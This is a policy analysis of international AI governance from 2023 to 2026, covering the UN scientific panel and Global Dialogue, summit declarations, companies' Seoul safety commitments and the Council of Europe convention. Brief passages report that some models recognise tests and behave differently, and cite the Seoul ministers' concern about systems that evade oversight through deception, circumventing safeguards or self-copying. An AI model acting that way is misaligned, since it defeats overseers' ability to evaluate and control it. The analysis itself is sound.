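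### Why states with little AI industry want all 193 in the room

In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries had taken part in all of them by then, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none. The seven must be the G7 members, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. The count shows that small forums exclude most states, but it does not measure how much influence the members had.

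The number of countries behind a position matters more at the UN. Tuvalu's vote in the General Assembly counts as much as that of the United States, and 134 developing countries bargain together as the Group of 77. A government with three diplomats in New York can leave much of the drafting to the group's negotiator.

These governments also have problems that AI-producing countries have little reason to raise. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). Most states therefore depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. In Tigrinya, which millions of people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has mistranslated intravenous antibiotics as intravenous insecticides. Models are also more likely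 to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Safeguards designed for users elsewhere may miss scams that use East African mobile money.

An equal vote does not bring equal influence over such problems. At a summit in Geneva that week, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the Global South more than a "performative" seat. She said agreement among 193 states was almost impossible (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

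### How the UN chose its scientists

Governments promised both bodies in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, then spent most of a year negotiating how they would work. Oweke, who represented the 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes those negotiations in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and have a bigger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the scientists. Both sides wanted to keep big technology companies at a distance.

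They settled the dispute largely by leaving out details. The June 2025 draft described both bodies in less detail than earlier versions, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, and the final text left the panel to write its own procedures.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, the most sensitive subject of the talks between the United States and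 China.

An open call drew more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The UN's telecommunications agency, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40, from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. China, Germany and the United States have two each, the maximum.

### The vote of 12 February 2026

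The General Assembly could have approved the list without a vote, as it did with two other appointments that day, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Russia, China and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

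The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and told the organisation to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine's delegate supported the panel but said the Russian expert had close links to institutions in Russia, including a state-owned bank. Britain voted yes and urged the panel's members to agree on rules for handling evidence and disagreement, and to publish them.

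The margin somewhat overstates the enthusiasm, because 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Some may have had no delegate present, and a state two years behind with its dues loses its vote, which can shut out the poorest members. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Togo had paid enough of their arrears to escape that rule.

The panel went ahead despite the American objection, and two US computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members. Because experts serve in a personal capacity, a government gains little standing from having a national on the panel, and Washington loses little expertise by opposing it.

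Spain has got more out of its UN seat than most countries have. It led the negotiations on the panel's founding resolution with Costa Rica, then offered to host the panel's first meeting in person. It is also one of the panel's three government donors, with Germany and Japan. Leading the negotiations is the best evidence of Spain's standing, because other governments had to accept it as a fair chair, while any rich country can offer money or a venue.

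### The preliminary report

The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It found that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late for policymakers to act. Developers design most safety tests of their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. There are no reliable methods yet for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

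Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They declined to recommend policies because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. However, Bengio said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

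The UN panel's report and the Safety Report agree on much, including the gap between what AI can do and what safety methods can ensure. But they share a leading scientist, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report repeatedly, so a government should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not shown that it is independent. The panel names its donors, including the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. It has published no declarations of members' interests, although by Oweke's count four of the 40 have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also object that the members presented a consensus when their mandate was to record disagreement, and that they never explained why they gave frontier risks so much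 space. These critics do not oppose the idea of a panel, and Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed it.

Some of these faults result from speed. The AI panel produced its first report in four months, without government approval of the text. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change takes six to seven years over each assessment, and governments approve the summaries of its reports. But publishing declarations of interest would have taken the AI panel little time, and would answer the complaint most likely to damage it among sceptical governments.

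### From Geneva to New York

The first Global Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. China's ambassador in Geneva spoke on the divides, the theme closest to the interests of most developing countries.

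The co-chairs reported four areas of emerging convergence, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out.

- AI holds promise for development if countries build the capacity to use it, since access alone is not enough.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist and call for sustained investment.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
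- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four deals with loss of control or the testing of frontier models, although safety was one of the themes and the panel had presented its findings on the first day. The co-chairs could report only points that enough delegations had raised, and delegations talked more about capacity.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of about 50,000 people. The General Assembly has asked them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. This is a harder task than their predecessors had, because governments are supposed to accept the wording. The Geneva meeting ended with a summary that two ambassadors wrote.

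That wording will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may decide then whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. Without a renewal, the New York Dialogue would be the last, although the panel's members have terms until February 2029. British officials will be finishing the Manchester Compact that same autumn. If the common understandings put computing power and skills first, developing countries can cite an agreed text against a compact that is mainly about control.

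### Capacity first or safety first

The organisers consulted governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups for six months before the Geneva meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups put safety first.

The result is a rough guide to opinion. The people who wrote in were probably more engaged with AI than the average official or citizen. A ranking also does not show how strongly anyone held a view, so a government that put safety second may still care about it. But the split matters to a country that wants to lead on safety, because the groups that also put safety first have no vote in the General Assembly.

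Such a country can narrow the gap, since part of what governments lack is the capacity to check AI. At the Geneva meeting Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, adds that developing countries need help with evaluating AI, setting standards for buying it and reporting incidents. Britain could offer help with all three. Burnham has already promised to share AISI's expertise, and a joint project to test whether models' safeguards hold in Hausa or Bengali would count as capacity-building for Nigeria or Bangladesh and also as safety research for Britain.

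British testers can meet only part of what developing countries ask for. These countries also want computing power, data and cheap access to models, which the testers cannot supply. China can point to free models and the United States to grants and export packages. A safety programme will win few allies if it asks governments to accept restrictions on AI before they have much of it to use. Independent checks, one of Burnham's four guardrails, are also of little use to a ministry with nobody qualified to carry them out or read the results.

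### Who is missing from the other agreements

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reviews who takes part in AI agreements outside the UN's new bodies. The chapter defines the "Global Majority", which is roughly the Global South, by a history of social and economic marginalisation. Its review is qualitative and covers treaties, strategies, draft laws and summit texts, with counts up to July 2025.

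| Agreement | Global Majority participation, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | None of the 16 signatories; five Latin American countries took part in the negotiations |
| OECD AI Principles | Four OECD members and five other countries |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Open to all 194 member states |
| Africa Declaration on AI | 49 of the 55 African Union members |

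The pattern supports the complaint about small forums, but five Latin American countries complicate it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention and had not signed it, so they had some chance to shape the text without accepting its duties. More often, countries sign agreements that others have already drafted, which Okolo and Raji argue should not count as inclusion. They want rotating leadership and regional working groups with real decision-making power.

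Okolo and Raji's review counts signatures and adherence, which do not show how much any delegation changed a text. Its section on standards bodies covers sets of principles and gives no membership counts for the organisations that write technical standards. Stokel-Walker's reporting fills part of that gap. In 2025 the UN's telecommunications agency adopted a standard for benchmarking the large models that underlie many AI products. A state-backed Chinese academy leads efforts to build a testing system around it. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs one of the agency's study groups, complained that Western executives no longer know what the agency is. Every state can join this work, but a country needs engineers with time to spare to influence a standard.

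Since July 2025, the General Assembly has created its two AI bodies (in August), India has hosted an AI summit, and China has founded WAICO. The presidents of Nigeria and Namibia joined Rwanda's on the telecommunications agency's new commission of leaders and executives, which cannot make rules. El Salvador joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. The absence that Okolo and Raji described is therefore shrinking fastest in forums that discuss access and development. Their finding still holds where governments discuss frontier models in detail, such as the network of testing institutes, in which Kenya remains the only African member.

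### Everyone in the room, or the few who matter most

Supporters of universal forums argue that broad participation makes rules more legitimate. A government is more likely to follow a rule it helped write, and AI systems reach users in every country, including those that no small group consulted. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the Dialogue a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation shrink. Supporters also make the practical argument that an incident-reporting system has gaps if 118 countries never join it, and that criminals can run an open model from any of those countries.

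Advocates of small forums answer that most of the decisions are made outside the UN. American and Chinese institutions produced 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025. If those two governments do not agree, the consent of the other 191 UN members changes little about how companies build frontier AI. Small groups can also discuss secrets that no official would raise in front of 163 delegations.

The claim about speed is the easiest of these to test, because two scientific reports followed similar paths. Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley in November 2023 and received the first full edition 14 months later. They agreed to create the UN panel in September 2024 and received a preliminary report 22 months later, with a full one due in 2027. The universal route through the UN was slower, mainly because governments took almost a year to settle the panel's terms.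 In exchange, the panel has the General Assembly's appointment, which the Safety Report lacks.

Small forums can be slow too. The G7 has not finished its talks on access to American models, and the US–China incident channel remains undefined. The UN can also act without unanimity on some matters. In February 117 states voted to appoint scientists over American opposition, which a group that works by consensus could hardly have done. But a majority cannot make an American company open its models to those scientists.

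Many people on both sides propose a division of labour in which small groups would write the technical rules and handle emergencies, while the UN would spread the results, help poorer states apply them and hear complaints. In a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised, one speaker compared the UN to the conductor of an orchestra, coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new rules. The panel's members likewise called a UN platform "one promising option" that would complement the summits and the network of testing institutes, though the panel, as a UN body, has an interest in that answer.

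The weakness of this arrangement is that the small groups would write first and set the terms, so the other states would again receive a finished text. Giving developing countries a few seats in the small groups would reduce this problem without slowing the work much. For example, adding Kenya and Brazil to the core group that Velasco and colleagues suggested for the AI summits would have brought it to 18 members.

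## What signing a non-binding declaration does

A government that did not help draft an AI text usually sees it when it is nearly finished, and must then decide whether to endorse it. Endorsing a declaration at the AI summits creates no legal duty, but governments still take the decision seriously. EU member states voted on the Paris statement four days before the summit opened, and India delayed the New Delhi declaration by a day to gather more endorsements.

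### Why governments choose informal texts

In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson explained why states often prefer agreements that fall short of a treaty. A state that ratifies a treaty publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it, which makes the promise more believable and breaking it more damaging. Informal agreements have a vaguer status, and Lipson thought governments choose them for that reason. Governments can avoid a conspicuous national pledge and a ratification fight at home, reach a deal quickly, and change or abandon it later.

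Governments can endorse a summit declaration quickly and abandon it even more easily. On 5 February 2025, the EU's member states opened a written vote on endorsing the Paris statement. It closed the next day with every delegation in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the Trump administration has since dropped much of that agenda without having to withdraw, notify anyone or ask Congress. The United States is still on the list of supporters.

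Lipson thought informal agreements could be important. Washington and Moscow ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with one. His notes also cover SALT II, a 1979 treaty on nuclear missiles that the United States never ratified. Its history shows that a government can observe limits it publicly condemns. In 1981 the State Department promised not to undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. Ronald Reagan told reporters in 1982 that SALT II "simply legitimizes an arms race", yet he renewed the promise in 1985 while accusing Moscow of violations.

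Informal agreements are easy to make, but they give states less assurance that others will comply. The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states choose them at all, because international promises are already hard to enforce and informal ones are even less credible. Verdier, in *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, distinguishes governments that gain from cooperating and will keep their word from those that gain from letting everyone else cooperate. Long negotiations and a ratification fight help to tell them apart, because an insincere government has less reason to go through them. An informal text avoids both, so either kind of government can sign without revealing which it is.

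These are arguments more than established findings. Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas. The AI summits offer only a small test, since governments have agreed on four main texts in a little over two years.

### The four texts side by side

In Seoul, leaders and ministers agreed on separate documents. The table uses the ministers' statement, which had wider support.

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
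|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, by the highest count | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, by the official list at the end of May 2026 |
| United States and China | Both | United States only | China only | Both |
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Help with chemical or biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight | No severe risks named | No severe risks named |
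| Most concrete promise | Support a research network; meet again in 2024 | Work on risk thresholds, with proposals before the Paris summit | A platform for public-interest AI; an observatory on AI's energy use | None; governments take note of voluntary projects |
| What followed | The Seoul summit and the International AI Safety Report | Closer work between testing institutes; no thresholds in the Paris statement | Energy observatory announced for April 2025 | Too early to judge |
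| Uses of the word "voluntary" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The Bletchley Declaration mattered mostly because of who signed it. Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. In the text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the two countries acknowledged that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or through failures to keep a system aligned with human intent, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. Stating a shared view makes it harder for an official to dismiss the danger as another country's invention, though it does not oblige anyone to act.

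The governments also promised further work, and they kept the easier promises. They met again in 2024 and supported the shared scientific assessment. It is difficult to say how much of this the declaration caused. A minister's account for the UK Parliament listed the assessment and Britain's new testing institute alongside the declaration, but Britain could have paid for both without it. The declaration probably did more to persuade other governments to nominate experts, because by signing it they had already agreed that the work was needed.

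Ministers went into far more detail in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). They recognised that a model could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and that a system might evade human oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the levels at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit.

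The Paris statement contains no thresholds, although the Seoul ministers had created an expectation of them. Nobody had to explain the omission publicly. The statement's supporters praised the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there, but the only dangers they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The statement did lead to practical work on other subjects. The International Energy Agency scheduled the launch of an observatory on AI and data centres for 10 April 2025, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*.

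Counts of the Paris supporters vary slightly. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two bodies. The New Delhi figures vary because countries kept joining. *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations on 21 February 2026, the day India released the text. Three days later, the total had risen from 88 to 91 after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) had reached 92 by the end of May, with Colombia the latest addition. It has 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development,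 a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions.

India's text covers access to AI, skills, science, energy and growth. On safety, the governments agreed that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The text does not mention weapons, human oversight, the earlier summits or the International AI Safety Report. It also uses weak verbs. For example, governments "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, which means only that they acknowledge it exists.

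### Whether softer wording buys signatures

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of countries signing more than tripled, while the language on severe risk disappeared. The four texts had different hosts and guest lists, which explain much of this pattern. Hosts may also have given up strong wording to win more support, as governments sometimes do.

The simplest explanation for why more countries endorsed India's declaration than Britain's is who attended each summit. All 28 countries represented at Bletchley endorsed the declaration there, so its strong wording did not deter any of them. All but Nigeria and Türkiye are also on India's list. The other 64 countries on that list had not been at Bletchley. Some of them might have accepted a sentence about catastrophic harm, but no host has proposed one to a group that large.

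Countries without a frontier AI industry do not always want safety language softened. At Seoul, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all accepted the most detailed text of the four. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign it. China's absence fits the idea of a trade-off between specific text and wide support, since China is one of the two countries whose companies matter most. Ireland's absence is a reason not to treat every missing name as an objection, because a government may simply not have sent a minister.

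The Paris statement is the hardest text for the theory to explain. It was much softer than Seoul's on severe risk, yet the United States and Britain declined to endorse it. Wording that reassures one government can put off another. The Paris supporters committed to sustainability, gender equality and the UN's planned AI bodies, and American officials have attacked the UN process and what they see as an obsession with climate and equity. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the American think tank CSIS, adds that inviting more than 100 countries made consensus much harder but served France's aim of attracting investment.

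The rival explanation, that the hosts' aims changed, is strongest for New Delhi. India wanted a summit about development and access. A draft dated 10 February, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. The draft predates the summit's closing days by more than a week, so India did not soften the language in a last-minute search for support. On 20 February, when India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters about the declaration's delay, he had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximise the number," he said, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026).

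That remark also shows that the two explanations overlap, because a long list of supporters was one of India's aims. The Brussels draft was already a revised version, so governments may have objected to stronger language in an earlier one. The text describes its projects as voluntary ten times even though it is non-binding, which suggests that the drafters expected some readers to fear that obligations would follow. The text is probably about access because of India's priorities, and its promises are probably so weak because India wanted signatures.

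### The American endorsement in New Delhi

The United States endorsed this text one day after Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the other delegations, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Kratsios criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He wanted governance to be local and advised governments against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic" or that sacrifice national self-determination.

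The United States also signed a separate declaration with India that day, promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust ai* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) covers the speech and the export programmes but does not mention the summit declaration. Little can be inferred from that omission, because India did not release the summit declaration's text until the next day.

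The endorsement is consistent with the speech, since India's text respects national sovereignty and refers to "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings saw an opening for voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, thought the wide support, especially from Washington, reflected the content of the text, which she called "another round of generic voluntary promises".

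Kratsios's own advice makes the US decision to endorse the declaration harder to explain, because a declaration without commitments is close to the symbolic effort he told others to avoid. But Washington was also courting India, the summit's host. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes this as a sign of warmer relations after a dispute over Russian oil. Endorsing India's text was an easy courtesy to a government that had just given Washington something it wanted. The timing supports this reading, but there is no public evidence of an explicit bargain.

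American conduct before and after the summit is a better guide to US policy than the signature. Nine days before the text came out, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel. Seven months later, it asked the G20 not to build new bodies to govern AI. The endorsement showed that Washington found the text compatible with its existing policy, which did not change before or after signing. This is what one would expect from Verdier's argument when a signature requires no sacrifice.

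Vague texts can also mislead. Lipson's notes describe the Basic Principles Agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1972. It was so ambiguous that it wrongly implied that the United States accepted the Soviet view of how the two countries should compete around the world, and the political scientist Alexander George called it a "pseudoagreement". A government would be making a similar mistake if it took the New Delhi list as evidence that Washington would help to build common AI rules. SALT II, which Reagan condemned, at least contained limits on missiles that each side could observe. India's text contains no limit, so nobody could show that the United States, or any of the other 91 endorsers, had broken it.

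### What companies promised in Seoul, and what they did

The summit promise that outsiders have tracked most closely came from companies. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 developers. The UK government added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) as late as 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, and the total reached 20.

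The commitments are more demanding than anything governments have endorsed at a summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main ones. Each company agreed to assess its frontier models for risk before deploying them and, as appropriate, before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The companies also agreed to publish these plans, usually called safety frameworks.

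By December 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

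All three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) are among the six that did not publish their plans on time. So are Mistral, which is French, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi. France hosted the summit at which the plans were due, and the United Arab Emirates is scheduled to host in 2028. The prestige of hosting was not enough to make either country's developer meet the deadline.

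Some of the twelve companies would have published safety policies anyway. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several companies began doing so in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, while Britain was urging developers to publish ahead of the Bletchley summit. For these companies, the commitments described what they were already doing. The deadline probably mattered more to companies that had no policy when they signed. The commitments also gave outsiders a common list against which to check all 20 signatories.

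Published frameworks can also be weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. The scores were low. Many promises were so vague that a reader could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field, since they measured AI companies against standards from industries with decades of practice, such as aviation and nuclear power.

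It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes independent reviewers for this reason, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission reviews. A company that hires its own reviewer chooses the scope of the review and perhaps who reads it, so the review would be stronger evidence than the company's own assurance but weaker than a government inspection.

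Sixteen companies made similar voluntary commitments to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how far they had kept them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41 per cent. Membership may be more a sign of compliance than a cause of it, because the companies that join are among the largest, with the most staff for safety work and the most to lose from a bad score. The association also publishes technical guidance that may help its members comply.

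Stelling and colleagues note that new legislation increasingly includes the frameworks in its reporting requirements, which makes them more consequential. The voluntary promise gave legislators an existing document that companies had accepted in principle, which is easier to write into law than a new one. A developer in a country without such a law can still ignore its promise.

India also obtained promises from companies, but on different subjects. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as Nolan describes them, ask developers to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. These measures would be useful to governments with little AI industry, but they would not require a company to withhold a dangerous model. Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, was glad to see any commitments and hoped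 they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, complained that delegates discussed loss of control and national security more urgently than ever in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

### Whether shared language holds governments to anything

Defenders of declarations often argue that repeated wording gradually influences governments, which get used to it and find it awkward to abandon. The G20 is a good place to look for this effect because its members have been writing about AI together since before the summits began. Turobov studied 71 documents on AI, covering nine successive presidencies from China's in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, and found no language of race or rivalry. Each chair kept the cooperative framing and introduced its own subjects. Argentina added education, Italy added accountability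 and transparency for workers, and Brazil added bias in hiring.

Turobov concludes that the G20 deliberately insulated AI governance from its members' other rivalries. Texts adopted by consensus cannot establish this, because governments may have kept those rivalries out of the texts either because they felt cooperative or because they expected a veto. Drafts and negotiators' notes could show which explanation is right, but the study covers only official documents.

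In September 2023, at a summit chaired by India, G20 members including the United States and China promised to promote cooperation on "international governance for AI". About five weeks later, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The shared language did not prevent the rivalry, though it may have given officials somewhere to meet while it continued. Turobov also acknowledges that the documents leave ownership, profit and market power in AI largely unexamined, and the members compete over these matters.

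Turobov's most ambitious claim is that the accumulated language limits what governments can do later and gives them a shared memory to use when tensions ease. The first part of this claim has held up poorly for the group's most powerful member, the United States, which accepted the phrase "international governance for AI" in 2023 but asked the same group in September 2026 not to build it. British negotiators preparing the Manchester Compact can still quote the 2023 wording, but their American counterparts can reply that a different administration agreed to it and that it never bound anyone.

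## Binding agreements and who joins them

A treaty binds the states that join it, unlike the G20's wording. Governments have signed two multilateral treaties devoted to AI since 2024: the Council of Europe's convention and the agreement that founded WAICO. Some campaigners want a third, to prevent superintelligence.

### Three measures of how binding a text is

In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question of whether an agreement is binding with three measures.

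- **Obligation** is how far states accept a rule as a legal duty, so that a state that breaks it has violated international law.
- **Precision** is how clearly the text defines what a state must, may or must not do.
- **Delegation** is how far states give a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, authority to interpret the rules, apply them, settle disputes or write new ones.

Obligation, precision and delegation each run from low to high, and they vary independently. The arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union were legally binding and set exact limits on missiles, but the two governments checked on each other and accepted no outside judge. The treaties therefore score high on obligation and precision and low on delegation.

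| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | None | Low; the firmest promises were to support a research network and meet again | None |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | High for states that ratify, once it takes effect | Low to moderate; many duties apply only "as appropriate" | Low; a conference of governments makes recommendations |
| WAICO agreement, 2026 | High in form, as a treaty | Low, judging by members' accounts of its functions | Low to moderate; a permanent organisation with no reported power to judge members |
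| Proposed ban on superintelligence | High | High; fixed red lines, each with a penalty | High; someone must decide when an outsider has crossed a line |

The scores measure how strong a commitment is but not what it covers. The Bletchley Declaration covers catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The Council of Europe's convention is more binding but excludes much of the work that produces those models.

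### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, began studying the idea of an AI treaty in 2019 and started drafting one in 2022. Its member states negotiated the text with 11 non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and with the EU, according to the Council of Europe's summary.

States that join the agreement published by the Council of Europe (2024) must keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a welfare office uses AI to help decide who receives a disability benefit, and the system significantly affects a claimant's rights, the state must have measures ensuring that officials document the system and that the claimant can learn enough about it to contest the decision. The claimant must also be able to complain to a competent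 authority. The state must assess the system's risks repeatedly and, where appropriate, require testing before first use. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with human rights, although each government makes that judgement for itself.

The drafters left states a good deal of room in these duties. Most of them oblige a state to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government whose existing laws are sufficient need not pass new ones. The duty to provide remedies applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require them. However, a government cannot join the convention and opt out of individual articles, because the only reservation allowed is for federal states, which may limit what they accept on behalf of their provinces or constituent states.

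Governments can start with a treaty that sets general duties and add precise ones later. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer contained few specific requirements. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set dates and quantities for cutting particular chemicals. The AI convention's preamble likewise allows for further instruments on specific issues. The ozone negotiators could name the chemicals they wanted to cut, but the governments that promised in Seoul to work on thresholds for severe AI risk have not agreed on any.

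### Companies, national security and unreleased models

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, a state can either apply the convention's principles and duties to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that respect the treaty's purpose and the state's existing human rights obligations. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

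Norway has promised to apply the convention's own duties to companies, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will rely on its AI Act. The remaining 18 signatories have not declared a choice and need not do so until they ratify. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the treaty's way of covering public and private users to the organisation in which governments negotiated it. This approach means two members could hold the same company to different standards and both comply.

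Governments kept security largely outside the convention. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defence altogether, so it would not affect the military uses of AI that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

A third exclusion, for research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", matters more for frontier AI. It does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November that developers use their strongest models internally for months before release. A developer could argue that these models are still in development, and a government could reply that the company's own researchers are already using them.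 Until the treaty takes effect, its members have no conference in which to settle the question.

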